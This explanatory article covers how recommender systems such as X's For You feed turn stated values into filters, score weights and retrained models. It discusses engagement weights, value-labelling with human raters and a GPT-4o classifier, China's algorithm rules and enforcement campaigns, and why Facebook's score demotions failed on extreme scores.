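# Making recommender systems follow stated values: filters, human review, retraining and the evidence that they work

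## How does a recommender decide what to show, and what would constrain it?

A recommender system is software that picks items for each person, such as posts, songs, news stories, job adverts or products, from a collection too large to look through. Unlike a search engine, it usually has no query, so it works from a record of what that person and people like them did before. The field goes back to the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, which used patterns across many users to suggest new items to each. Today's large systems learn from data which posts suit which reader, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Training fits a model's internal numbers (its parameters) to logs of engagement, which includes clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. The model then estimates what each person will do next, and a component called the ranker uses those estimates to score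 items.

Platforms, legislators and users want recommenders to do more than predict behaviour well. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) defines values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life" and lists about thirty that bear on recommenders, including privacy, mental health, factual accuracy and tolerance. The list draws on four earlier compilations and a workshop whose participants were almost all from the United States, and the paper does not claim that it is universal. Several of the values conflict. For example, free expression lets one user post things that make another feel threatened, and privacy rules out guessing that someone has an illness, even where an early warning would help. An operator therefore cannot simply build in "human values" as a whole, but can write down a particular aim or limit, called a stated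 value, such as keeping dieting videos away from teenagers, and try to make the system respect it. Whether the system does so depends a good deal on where in the system the stated value is applied.

Companies usually keep their recommenders secret. X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommender, first in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. On 20 January 2026 it released code from the newer system behind the For You feed, which users see by default. Researchers complained that this release revealed too little to outsiders, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised a new version every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X published a big update on 15 May; Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, counted 187 changed files and noted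 that the January code had been readable but not runnable. A far bigger update on 13 August made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and included the weights X gives to different kinds of engagement.

### One request through the For You feed

The README for the May code (X, 2026) describes what happens when a user opens the app. The software first fetches the user's context: recent likes, replies and shares, the accounts they follow, and the words they have muted. It then gathers candidate posts. A store called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from followed accounts. For posts by strangers, a learned retrieval model converts the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, then fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. *A Like Is Worth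 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code whose author used AI to help trace it, puts the resulting pool at a few thousand posts.

Before scoring, a first round of filters removes ineligible posts, including duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked or muted authors, and posts containing muted words.

The remaining posts go to a model called Phoenix. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that the company xAI had released. For each post, Phoenix estimates the probability that the user will take each of a set of actions. The May README lists fifteen. Eleven are actions such as liking, replying, reposting, watching a video or following the author, and the other four (tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting) are signs of displeasure. By August the number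 of predictions had grown to about sixty, and some were of quantities, such as how many seconds a user will spend looking.

X built Phoenix so that a post gets the same prediction no matter which other candidates are in the pool. This lets X store scores and reuse them when someone refreshes the feed within three minutes. However, Phoenix cannot adjust for the same author appearing eight times in one morning, so variety has to come from outside Phoenix.

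After the software combines the predictions into a single score, further rules adjust the ranking. In the August code, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down towards a floor of 25%. These percentages fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of posts by that author already counted. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from followed accounts. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by a small author to around fifteenth place. Finally, a selection step weighs each post's score against its similarity to other posts, so that near-identical posts don't crowd the top.

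Fifty posts get through, and the user sees 35 of them. The other fifteen are there to replace any dropped at the last check. In that check, the software applies a separate set of visibility rules to allow each post, put it behind a warning or drop it, for reasons such as spam, violence or gore. The rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, reported that with the August release X also began testing a tool that shows people which visibility-limiting labels it has put on their account or posts. The software adds adverts last, and may reorder ordinary posts so that each advert sits beside something inoffensive.

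X writes in the README that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that somebody designed because they thought it would matter. The old Twitter ranker had hundreds of them, according to the newsletter post *X just open sourced its algorithm*. The claim is credible as a description of how Phoenix predicts behaviour, because the model learns from engagement histories which patterns matter. But it does not describe the whole pipeline, since the filters are rules that people wrote, the author-diversity rule is a heuristic, and somebody at X has to choose the weights.

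### From predictions to a score

The combining step is short enough to write on one line:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The software multiplies each action's probability by its weight and adds up the results. Weights are positive for wanted actions and negative for unwanted ones. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. Post A is a pleasant photograph, and post B is an argument.

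| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score with report at −100 | Score with report at −200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

With the first set of weights, A, the photograph, gets 0.10 from likes and 0.20 from replies and loses 0.10 for reports, for a total of 0.20. B, the argument, gets 0.05 from likes and 0.50 from replies and loses 0.30 for reports, for a total of 0.25, so it ranks above A. Doubling the report weight subtracts another 0.10 from A and another 0.30 from B. Their totals fall to 0.10 and −0.05, and A ranks first. Phoenix, or any model in its place, would make the same predictions in both cases, since only the weight changed.

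X's real weights became public in August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the fullest list:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Ordinary share | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Clicking through to the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
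| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting | −234 |

These numbers are easy to misread. Since 234 is 468 times 0.5, a story spread that one report wipes out 468 likes, and on 14 August X added a comment to the code to correct it. The weights multiply the chance that this viewer will report the post. They do not multiply a count of reports already made. X also explained that the predicted chance of a report is, on average, more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like. That changes the picture considerably. If the average chance of a like is p, likes contribute 0.5p to the average score, and reports take away less than 234 × p/1000, or 0.234p. The most fearsome number in the table therefore costs the average post less than half of what likes bring in. It bites only where the model expects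 unusual trouble. (Posts A and B would both score below zero under X's real weights, because their invented report chances, at one hundredth or more of the chance of a like, are far above what X describes as normal.)

For the same reason, the table is a poor guide to what X cares about. X sets the weights partly to make up for how rare an action is, so a large weight may reflect strong approval, a rare action or both. Social Media Today, following a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, took the table to mean that a copied link is worth 40 times a like and that brands should aim for shares. Working out how much of that difference reflects approval would require knowing how often each action happens.

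People at X wrote some of their goals for the platform directly into the score. They wanted more conversation between acquaintances, so when two users follow each other, the August code adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 for their original posts. A likely reply between them therefore counts four times as much as usual, but a post gains almost nothing if the model predicts that the user is unlikely to reply. Phoenix did not learn this preference, and no filter or diversity rule could produce the same effect.

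### Three levels at which a value can take hold

A platform can apply a stated value to the list shown, to the score the system maximizes, or to what the model has learned. X's code has an example of each. The visibility rules change the list by removing posts, without changing any weight or prediction. The report weight changes the score. What the model has learned is stored in Phoenix's parameters, which link a person's history to the probability of each action, and in those of the retrieval model, which determine whose posts enter the pool. Applying a value there requires retraining the models on new data, new labels or a new objective, in a way that changes the parameters. The boundaries between the three are not perfectly sharp. The author-diversity rule multiplies scores, but it runs after the sum and depends on what else is in the list, so it belongs with the list more than with the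 score.

Success with the list is weak evidence of success at the other two levels. In the same example, a post C insults the user's political side and has a 0.02 chance of a like, a 0.12 chance of a reply and a 0.002 chance of a report. Under the original weights it scores 0.02 + 1.20 − 0.20 = 1.02, about four times the score of post B. The platform has a rule against hostility, so a classifier (a model that estimates whether an item has a given property) flags C and a filter removes it. The feed now complies, but the score still rewards provocation as much as before. The next insult, worded so that the classifier misses it, will also score about 1.02 and go to the top. The filter has to catch every such post because the steps before it still rank them highly.

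Suppose the platform drops the filter and cuts the reply weight from 10 to 1. Post C falls to −0.06 and post A, at 0.02, leads the feed. This changes what the system maximises, so it affects even insults that no classifier has flagged. The model is unchanged and still correctly predicts that this user has a 12% chance of replying to an insult. If a later team restores the old weight, or builds a new product on the same predictions, the insults return the same day. The new weight also doesn't affect retrieval, which runs before scoring and still fetches posts that resemble the user's past engagement.

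A filter can be a better tool than a deeper change when the stated value is an absolute limit, as with illegal material, provided that the filter can recognise what it has to stop. A weight in the score only makes a post less likely to appear, and enough predicted likes can still outweigh it. But a list that is clean because of a filter is not evidence that the score or the model follows the value.

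The model can also acquire a tendency that no one wrote into it. A comment in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that Musk would not need to have programmers code a right-wing slant into X. According to the comment, emotional and insulting posts draw a disproportionate share of reactions, and a model trained on reactions will learn this pattern without being programmed to. Reading the rules and weights in the published code would not show whether this happened, because such a slant would be in the model's parameters.

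Over time the levels also affect one another. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes a loop in which people's behaviour produces the data that trains the algorithm, and the algorithm determines what they see, which shapes their behaviour. A filter therefore changes the logs used to train the next model, but that model won't necessarily learn the value behind the filter. Posts that nobody sees collect neither replies nor reports, so the filter may only leave the new model with less data about posts of that kind.

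### Engagement as a proxy

All of this matters more because engagement is not a good measure of what people value. Platforms use it as a proxy in the scoring formula because their systems can't record what people value directly, while engagement data is plentiful and easy to collect.

A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with Ziv Epstein as first author and Michael Bernstein as senior author, tested the proxy on X. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), 715 X users completed a survey that measured their values on a standard psychological scale of 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism. The researchers then used the same scale to score the posts in each person's For You feed and in their Following feed, which shows accounts they chose to follow. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to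 be amplified into For You than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people engage more with what they disagree with, and that the platform treats even an angry reply as a sign that the user wants more such posts.

The scoring formula allows that mistake. None of the fifteen actions in the May README distinguishes a furious reply from a friendly one, so both get the same positive weight. The negative weights offset this only when the model also predicts that the user will mute, block or report, so they miss people who argue with a post without doing any of these.

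The comparison may be a little unfair to the ranker. People choose whom to follow, presumably with their values in mind, so almost any feed that includes posts from strangers would match those values less well. That could explain part of the gap between the two feeds, but it doesn't explain why people react more to posts they dislike. The second finding is the one that weakens the case for using engagement as a measure.

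Lerman gives a more general explanation of why the proxy fails, separating three things that engagement data do not distinguish. Behaviour is what people do. Preferences are what they want, which can differ between an impulse and a considered judgement. Values are longer-lasting commitments, though they too may shift with what people see. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and vary less between people, so they are easier to predict, and a system that optimises for prediction will tend to favour them. On this view, a ranker can get better at predicting clicks while serving its users no better, or worse. The paper is a theoretical argument that draws on other people's experiments, and its largest claims, about polarisation and teenage mental health, go well beyond what those experiments establish. Lerman acknowledges that the causal effect of social media on mental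 health is still in dispute. The narrower point, that a record of behaviour is not enough to determine what the person wanted, does not depend on those claims. Other researchers have called this the inversion problem, in which the system has to infer a state of mind from an action that several states of mind could produce.

Even without personalisation, people's clicks partly depend on what a list puts in front of them, including when they click on things they like. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman recounts, participants rated songs by unknown artists in a list ordered by earlier downloads. Songs that happened to get an early lead were more visible and so gained more downloads. Popularity varied widely between identical runs of the experiment, and a song's quality, measured separately in a control group, was a poor predictor of its popularity.

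A platform could instead ask people what they want. The Stanford team has built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's own declared values, though Epstein concedes that it could end up echoing personal taste. Stray and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a system can infer that a user has an eating disorder, research links dieting videos to bad outcomes for such people, and the user asks for dieting videos. Ranking by engagement or by the user's request would show the videos, while following a stated value of protecting health would mean withholding them. A platform that withholds them can no longer rely on clicks to identify them. Someone has to define what counts as a dieting video and then find those videos among millions of uploads.

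## How do human reviewers and classifiers turn a stated value into labels?

A ranker cannot act on a value until someone turns it into labels. A label is a recorded judgement about one item, such as that a video promotes dieting or that a post rates 4 out of 6 for hostility. Reviewers produce some labels, classifiers produce many more, and some platforms also ask creators to label their own work. All three need a statement of the value, but most of the statements they get are too vague to use as written.

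### Who states the value

Companies put their values into public guidelines and more detailed instructions for reviewers. Which values end up in the software depends partly on who translates them. For *Project HERMES*, the Slovak research institute KInIT asked several groups to rank 31 values, using a list based on one by Stray and colleagues. The researchers then translated values into norms, norms into design requirements, and requirements into technical solutions. Business participants put organisational goals and efficiency first, while outsiders stressed well-being and effects on society. Developers leaned towards values they could turn into requirements, such as accuracy and transparency. A system can therefore leave out a value because nobody found a way to measure it, even if nobody decided against it.

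Users can now state some preferences directly. On 16 June 2026 Threads, Meta's text-based network, launched a tool called "Your Algo", according to *Social media’s next evolution* (2026). Users can privately ask for more or less of a topic for one, three or seven days. In China, the short-video app Douyin lets users review what they have watched and adjust their preferences, and the lifestyle network Xiaohongshu has added an "Explore More" button, according to Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (May 2025).

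These are mostly requests about topics, and even when a tool lets people set values, they use it for other purposes. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) gave people sliders for 19 values and asked some participants to think aloud. One participant cared about protecting nature but turned that slider down because they expected Twitter users to amplify the worst of any discussion about it. Another turned up "achievement" to get more posts about AI and was also shown a motivational speaker.

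Governments also state values. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce certain risks from their recommenders, and China has gone further by telling platforms which values to promote.

### China's provisions on recommendation algorithms

Four Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the rules, *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. In DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), Article 6 requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy". No article defines either phrase. An earlier set of draft rules was more specific, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’*. They required platforms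 to steer people towards material on Xi Jinping Thought and the country's economic and social development, and away from sexually suggestive content, extravagant lifestyles and celebrity gossip.

Article 11 requires platforms to set up mechanisms for human intervention and user choice, and to show content that fits mainstream values on front pages and in trending searches, selected topics, ranked lists and pop-up windows. An editor can fill all of those places by hand, so a platform could probably meet much of this duty without changing its personalised ranker.

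Article 10 bars platforms from recording keywords from unlawful or harmful material as a user's interests and basing recommendations on them, which limits the information about a person that the ranker can use. Article 8 prohibits models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and a company that took this seriously would have to examine the objective its models optimise. Article 9 requires a database of features for recognising unlawful and harmful information.

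Article 12 encourages 内容去重, which means removing duplicate content and so changes only the list. DigiChina translates the term as "content de-weighting", which sounds like a change to scores.

Article 14 forbids platforms from using algorithms to manipulate ranked lists or control trending searches in order to influence public opinion. But Article 11 requires them to intervene in the same lists to promote mainstream values. The two articles are compatible only if Article 14 covers just the influence the state has not asked for.

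Article 31 allows fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) for breaches of certain articles, including 8 and 10, when a platform refuses to correct the breach or the circumstances are grave. Oddly, these fines don't cover Articles 6 and 11, which contain the duties to promote mainstream values. Article 32 refers breaches of those two articles to other laws and rules.

In practice, regulators have relied on campaigns. The CAC and three other agencies ran one against algorithm problems from November 2024 to February 2025. Several leading platforms then adjusted how they gave extra weight to "positive energy" content, how much choice users had and how varied recommendations were, according to a Yicai editorial, *加强平台数据、算法等方面监管需要更多“工具”* (2026). But MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025) reported in May that the CAC still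 found the quality of recommended content poor.

In September 2025 the authorities began penalising platforms over their trending lists. They started with Xiaohongshu, followed by the microblogging service Weibo and the video app Kuaishou, and soon afterwards the news app Toutiao and the browser UC (Caixin Global, 2025). One complaint was that a platform's main lists hyped celebrities' personal news and trivia. China Daily (2025) reported that the legal basis for the enforcement was a set of content rules from 2020, which fits with Article 32 referring such matters to other rules.

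In January 2026, the regulator moved on to delivery, ride-hailing and other service platforms, with a list of prohibited algorithm practices. Platforms made 63 changes in response, including to how they allocate orders and how much commission they take, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *源清流清乾坤朗* (2026). But in May, Yicai reports, the CAC complained that some platforms were fixing only selected problems or waiting for competitors to move first.

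Zhuang Rongwen, the regulator's head, says that 828 million items were removed and 170 million accounts penalised between 2021 and 2025 (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items*). These totals count removals and penalties, and don't show whether the rankers now promote different content.

### From a sentence to a number

A campaign against entertainment livestreams hosted by groups of performers shows how platforms turn a broad complaint into something software can detect. The regulator objected to vulgar content, game rules that push viewers to send paid gifts, and harm to minors. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入推进网络娱乐团播乱象整治工作* (2026), Kuaishou then wrote more detailed review standards and worked to make its systems recognise vulgar games more accurately. Bilibili, a video site, removed features that encouraged gifts, such as point multipliers. Xiaohongshu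 limited the reach of streams with constant shouting at viewers or contests with no real content. A reviewer can recognise constant shouting far more reliably than vulgarity, but a quiet vulgar stream would pass the shouting rule.

Suppose a platform wants people to treat each other with respect. We can follow that value through every step in the research by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, which uses Schwartz's theory of basic values, the same psychological scale of 19 values as in the Stanford comparison of For You and Following feeds. Schwartz calls this value "interpersonal conformity". On the sliders it is called "respect" and defined as "Avoiding upsetting or harming other people".

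The definition leaves a good deal to the rater's judgement. A joke about a politician will upset some people, and so may a sincere description of a war. Raters therefore practise on examples before they judge real posts. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes how raters labelled the data that the researchers used to check their classifier. Raters first learned the values from posts written to express them unmistakably, then had to pass a test on four more posts. Those who passed rated 30 posts each, giving usable ratings for 5,211 posts. To save time, raters started with broad groups of values and opened only the groups they thought a post expressed. Respect is in the "conservation" group, with tradition and security, so a rater who didn't think a friendly post expressed that group would never have reached the question about respect.

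The classifier was GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers gave it the 19 definitions, two posts they had scored themselves, and the new post with its images and links. They didn't train it on the ratings. For each value, GPT-4o returned a whole number from 0 to 6, where 1 means the post slightly supports the value and 6 means it strongly does.

A score of 0 means either that the value is absent or that the post contradicts it, so a weather report and a string of insults both get 0 for respect. A platform could use these labels to raise respectful posts, but giving respect more weight would not rank the insults below the weather report. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) uses the same theory with a different rule. Under its guidelines, "Even if a sentence violates the value, it still expresses it", and annotators record separately whether the sentence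 supports or violates the value. An insult can therefore score high for respect and also be marked as violating it. Both rules are reasonable, but combining the two sets of labels without accounting for the difference would produce meaningless results.

A ranker that multiplies labels by weights can use the numbers directly. A filter needs a threshold, a score above which it treats the post as having the property. In an invented example, a classifier for hostility scores a million posts from 0 to 1, and 10,000 of them really are hostile:

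| Threshold | Hostile posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 6,000 | 990 | 86% |

At the lower threshold, the classifier wrongly flags only 2% of harmless posts, but most of its flags are wrong because harmless posts outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1. Raising the threshold prevents most of these false flags but lets another 3,000 hostile posts through. The definition of respect doesn't determine which error is worse, so whoever sets the threshold decides, often through a technical setting that no published guideline mentions.

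### Ranking feeds by nineteen values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked the classifier on about 4,500 posts that at least four people had rated. They compared GPT-4o's score with the average human score, and each person's score with the average of the other raters. For example, if four people score a post 0, 2, 2 and 4 for respect, the average is 2, and a model that answers 3 is off by 1. The two people who answered 2 match the average of the others, while the other two are each off by about 2.67, so the average human error is about 1.33. Over all posts and values, the model's average error was 0.95 and a single person's was 1.07. For respect, the figures were 0.90 and 0.94. The model also had the lower error on a measure that gives large errors more weight, 1.45 against 1.74.

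In the paper's breakdown by value, the model did worse than a single rater on stimulation, achievement and personal security. (The main text lists hedonism instead of personal security, but the figures for hedonism favour the model.) People disagreed most about caring, where a single rater was off by 1.62 on average.

This is decent evidence that GPT-4o can stand in for one of these raters, but weaker evidence that it can find the rare posts that express a value strongly. Most posts don't express most values, so an answer of 0 is often close to right, and the model can have a low average error while rating those rare posts poorly.

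The researchers then ranked posts by a weighted sum, as X does, but with value labels in place of predicted actions. Weights run from −1 to 1. If a user sets respect to 1 and achievement to −0.5, a post labeled 4 for respect and 2 for achievement scores 4 − 1 = 3. Posts with equal scores stay in X's order. A browser extension collected the posts from each participant's For You feed, so the new formula could reorder only posts that X's ranker had already chosen. The method changed the order of the list but not X's objective or model.

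In March 2025 the team tested whether people could tell a value-ranked feed from X's own ranking. The 141 participants in the United States first completed a 57-question survey of their values. The software then took up to about 270 posts from each participant's feed and built two lists of twenty, one with the posts that scored highest for a value the participant held strongly and one in X's order. Participants chose which list contained more content reflecting that value, and did this for four values. They picked the value-ranked list in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 89.7% for caring.

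For respect it was 47.1%, no better than guessing. Only 17 people saw that comparison, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 71%. Still, the result is surprising given the accuracy check, in which the model agreed with the raters on respect about as well as a person did. One possible reason is that abusive and neutral posts are both labelled zero, while people may notice respect in a feed mainly because nobody is being abusive.

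In a second experiment, in July 2025, 250 participants used the sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their own feed in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. Combining several values made the feed somewhat harder to recognise.

All 19 sliders worked for 47 of these participants, who produced four feeds each, 188 in total. The researchers compared each feed's order with X's using Kendall's tau, which is the share of post pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On this scale of −1 to 1, the mean was 0.06. If there were no ties, the two rankings agreed on 53% of pairs on average. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

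Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. A tau of about zero cannot support that on its own, because sorting the posts alphabetically would give the same result. The claim gets a little support from two other findings. People could often recognise their feeds, and their slider settings correlated moderately (0.39 on average) with their answers to the values survey. But the researchers did not ask people in the recognition tests which feed they would rather read, and each person used the system only once. The experiments show that labels can turn a user's settings into a visibly different list, but not whether people would be glad of that list after a month.

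The paper also finds that hedonism and stimulation were the strongest values in the original For You feeds, and attributes this to ranking by engagement. But without a sample of all the posts X could have shown, it is hard to know how much of this comes from the ranker and how much from what people post.

### What human reviewers do

In recommender systems, human reviewers label examples for building or testing a classifier, decide what happens to particular items, and judge whether a proposed change has improved whole lists of recommendations.

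Labelling examples takes relatively few people. A few thousand rated posts were enough to test GPT-4o, which then labelled the 212,663 posts of the second experiment. Judging lists also takes little work, because a sample is enough. The first experiment collected 564 choices between two lists, which gave the 76.1% result a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. A platform could run similar comparisons before it changes its weights, as long as it asks people which list better fits the stated value. Asking which list they like more would reintroduce much of the problem with using clicks.

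Reviewing individual items can take thousands of people. In April 2018, after Chinese regulators ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke app, its founder Zhang Yiming published an apology saying that the company's products had departed from "socialist core values". He promised to increase the number of reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000 and to build correct values into the company's technology. The reviewers would judge individual items, and anyone with access to the payroll could check whether they had been hired. Outsiders had no comparable way to check the promise about technology, which would have required changes to scores or models. Toutiao, the company's main product in 2018, was still in trouble over its trending topics seven years later.

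Even 10,000 reviewers can check only a small share of the uploads on a large platform. On a hypothetical platform with 100 million uploads a day, they would cover 10% if each reviewed 1,000 items a day. That is a demanding pace, with 29 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift. Coverage would fall to 5% if two people checked each item, and to 2.5% with four, the minimum for the posts in the GPT-4o check.

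Platforms have too few reviewers to check every post closely, so they send them to the posts that the most people see. Douyin combines machine and human review in up to three rounds, and applies more checks and stricter standards as a video's audience grows, according to Ganhuoku (2025), which reproduces the company's account. This is sensible because a small share of videos usually gets most of the views. However, the ranker largely determines which videos become popular, so the strictest check comes after the ranker has promoted the video. A dieting video that reaches only a few thousand people, most of them teenagers with eating disorders, might never get the stricter review.

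Once a reviewer has rejected a video, the platform can store a description of it and use matching software to block copies automatically. During a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, large Chinese platforms expanded their databases of manipulated faces, cloned voices and known violations, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Beijing's regulators also told platforms to get better at catching new variants of banned material, which systems that work from past examples are most likely to miss.

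Delay also limits what even a correct decision can achieve. If a post's hourly views halve every four hours, it has had 87.5% of its eventual views after twelve hours, so a decision made then can prevent at most 12.5% of them.

Fact-checking takes more work than most kinds of review, because checkers have to find documents and telephone people. From 2016 Meta paid independent organisations to check posts on Facebook and later on Instagram. When they rated a post false, Meta added a warning, showed the post to fewer people and looked for copies. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, in which users write corrections and vote on them. The notes don't reduce a post's reach, so American users lost the fact-checkers' effect on ranking as well as their warnings.

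Labelling items when they are published can avoid the delay. At Swedish Radio, the public broadcaster, editors rate each news story for its importance and for how well it reflects the broadcaster's public-service aims. The broadcaster's app uses these ratings in the score that orders stories, so it can rank an important story above one that would get more clicks. This works because the broadcaster makes everything it recommends and employs the people who know the stories. It would be hard to do on a network where users upload 100 million items a day.

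Weibo gives a similar role to news organisations, which in China are under state supervision. They can mark their posts with labels such as "original", "warm", "rumour refuted" or "official response", and Weibo uses the labels to give original content extra weight in recommendations. Its chief executive, Wang Gaofei, described this system at a 2025 forum covered by Li, Lei and Zhou (2025) in *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法*. Because the organisations gain audience from labels they apply to their own posts, they have an incentive to apply them generously. Wang also said that media organisations were the source of 96% of the social and current-affairs topics on Weibo's trending list in 2024.

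China has since extended labelling to ordinary creators. According to China Daily's *短视频内容标注 content labeling for short videos*, creators must now label a short video before publishing it. Platforms must offer six required labels and correct missing or wrong ones, including on older videos. Creators now make the first judgement instead of reviewers, but someone still has to check for deliberately false labels.

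### What a label leaves out

Careful raters often disagree. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators read 1,000 short Russian texts and picked the most prominent of ten Schwartz values in each. Every text had two annotators, working separately with a guide to the values beside them. They chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts. With ten values, two people choosing at random would agree about 10% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

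κ = (0.624 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.58

Two language models had already agreed on a main value for each text. At least one of the two annotators chose that value for 95% of the texts, and both chose it for 61%. A platform could truthfully report either number as the rate at which people confirm its labels.

Some of this disagreement is error, which better training or more raters would reduce. Other disagreement arises because a text can express both tradition and security, or because readers with different backgrounds can find the same joke affectionate or insulting. Averaging their scores can produce a label, such as 3 out of 6, that may describe nobody's reaction. A classifier that matches the average looks accurate even if it is consistently wrong about how one group of readers interprets such posts.

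A more basic objection is that a label captures only the part of a value that raters can see in a single item. Respect, for example, depends on who is speaking to whom and on what happened before. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which platforms treated posts as hate speech when members of minority groups were describing abuse they had received. The posts contained the words the rule was meant to catch, but their purpose was the opposite of hate speech. If a ranker promotes whatever scores well on such labels, creators also have a reason to produce the visible signs of a value without the rest of it.

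Language models make it easier to change the definition a classifier uses. Older classifiers learned a property from thousands of labelled posts, so changing its definition meant relabelling many of them. A language model takes the definition as text, so a platform can add a page of exceptions, such as that quoting an insult to report it doesn't count as insulting someone, and apply the new version the same day. Researchers have used language-model classifiers in field trials of re-ranked feeds.

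A longer definition helps with values whose difficult cases somebody can describe, but it doesn't supply missing facts. GPT-4o saw each post's text, images and links but not who wrote it, and the researchers acknowledge that the author can change how people read a post. A longer definition also can't settle whose reading should count when readers disagree. The researchers suggest building separate classifiers for different groups of users, which might fit each group better but would require the platform to decide how to group them. Their results also provide little evidence about long definitions, because they defined each value for the model in a single phrase.

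## Do filters and demotions keep unwanted content out of feeds?

Once a post has a label, the platform can filter it out or demote it. A demoted post is still eligible to appear, but its score is cut, so it appears lower in the feed or not at all. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes posts that break its rules and demotes some posts that it allows but would rather not spread.

Demotion is attractive mainly because labels are often wrong. At the lower threshold in the earlier hostility example, a filter would remove more than two harmless posts for every hostile one, while a demotion would only reduce the harmless posts' audience. Facebook has also demoted posts that its systems flagged as possibly breaking the rules but that still needed a human check, according to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). The drawback is that the audience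 a post loses depends on the scores of everything else in the pool as well as on the size of the demotion.

### The posts that scored a billion

A common way to demote a post is to multiply its score by a number below 1. If the post has s points and the platform multiplies them by d, the post drops below a rival with r points only when

d × s < r, which means d < r / s

Halving a post's score moves it below only those posts that had more than half its original score. This can push it far down the feed when scores are close together, but a post with more than twice the score of any other stays at the top.

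In 2019, Facebook found that its demotions failed to push down some very high-scoring posts, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), which drew on internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had shared with US regulators. When Facebook's systems judged a post to be bad, the company could halve its score, which pushed most such posts far down. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a Facebook data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. A billion-point post still had 500 million points after its score was halved, so it stayed at the top. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

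A post with a billion points would rank below a post with 300 only if its score were cut to less than 0.00003% of the original (300 / 1,000,000,000). Facebook would have had to halve the score 22 times. It could hardly apply a cut that large to every flagged post, because a flagged post with an ordinary score of 300 would drop to 0.00009, which would effectively delete it.

If a score like X's sums only probabilities multiplied by fixed weights, it can't grow without limit. No probability is greater than 1, so the score can't exceed the total of the positive weights. Facebook's formula presumably included something with no such limit, such as raw counts or boosts that multiply one another. Seven tenfold boosts, for example, would raise a post's score from 100 to a billion.

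One remedy is to cap scores before demoting. Suppose three flagged posts compete with a harmless post that has 300 points:

| Treatment of flagged posts | Post with 1 billion | Post with 800 | Post with 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve | 500 million | 400 | 250 |
| Cap at 1,000, then halve | 500 | 400 | 250 |
| Cap at 500, then halve | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Filter | removed | removed | removed |

Halving alone puts only the 500-point post below the harmless one. Capping scores at 1,000 before halving them removes the extreme score, but two flagged posts still rank above the harmless one. The cap has to be below 600 to guarantee that halving puts a flagged post below a 300-point post. If the software instead halves first and then caps at 1,000, a score of a billion becomes 500 million and then 1,000, so halving has no effect on that post's final score.

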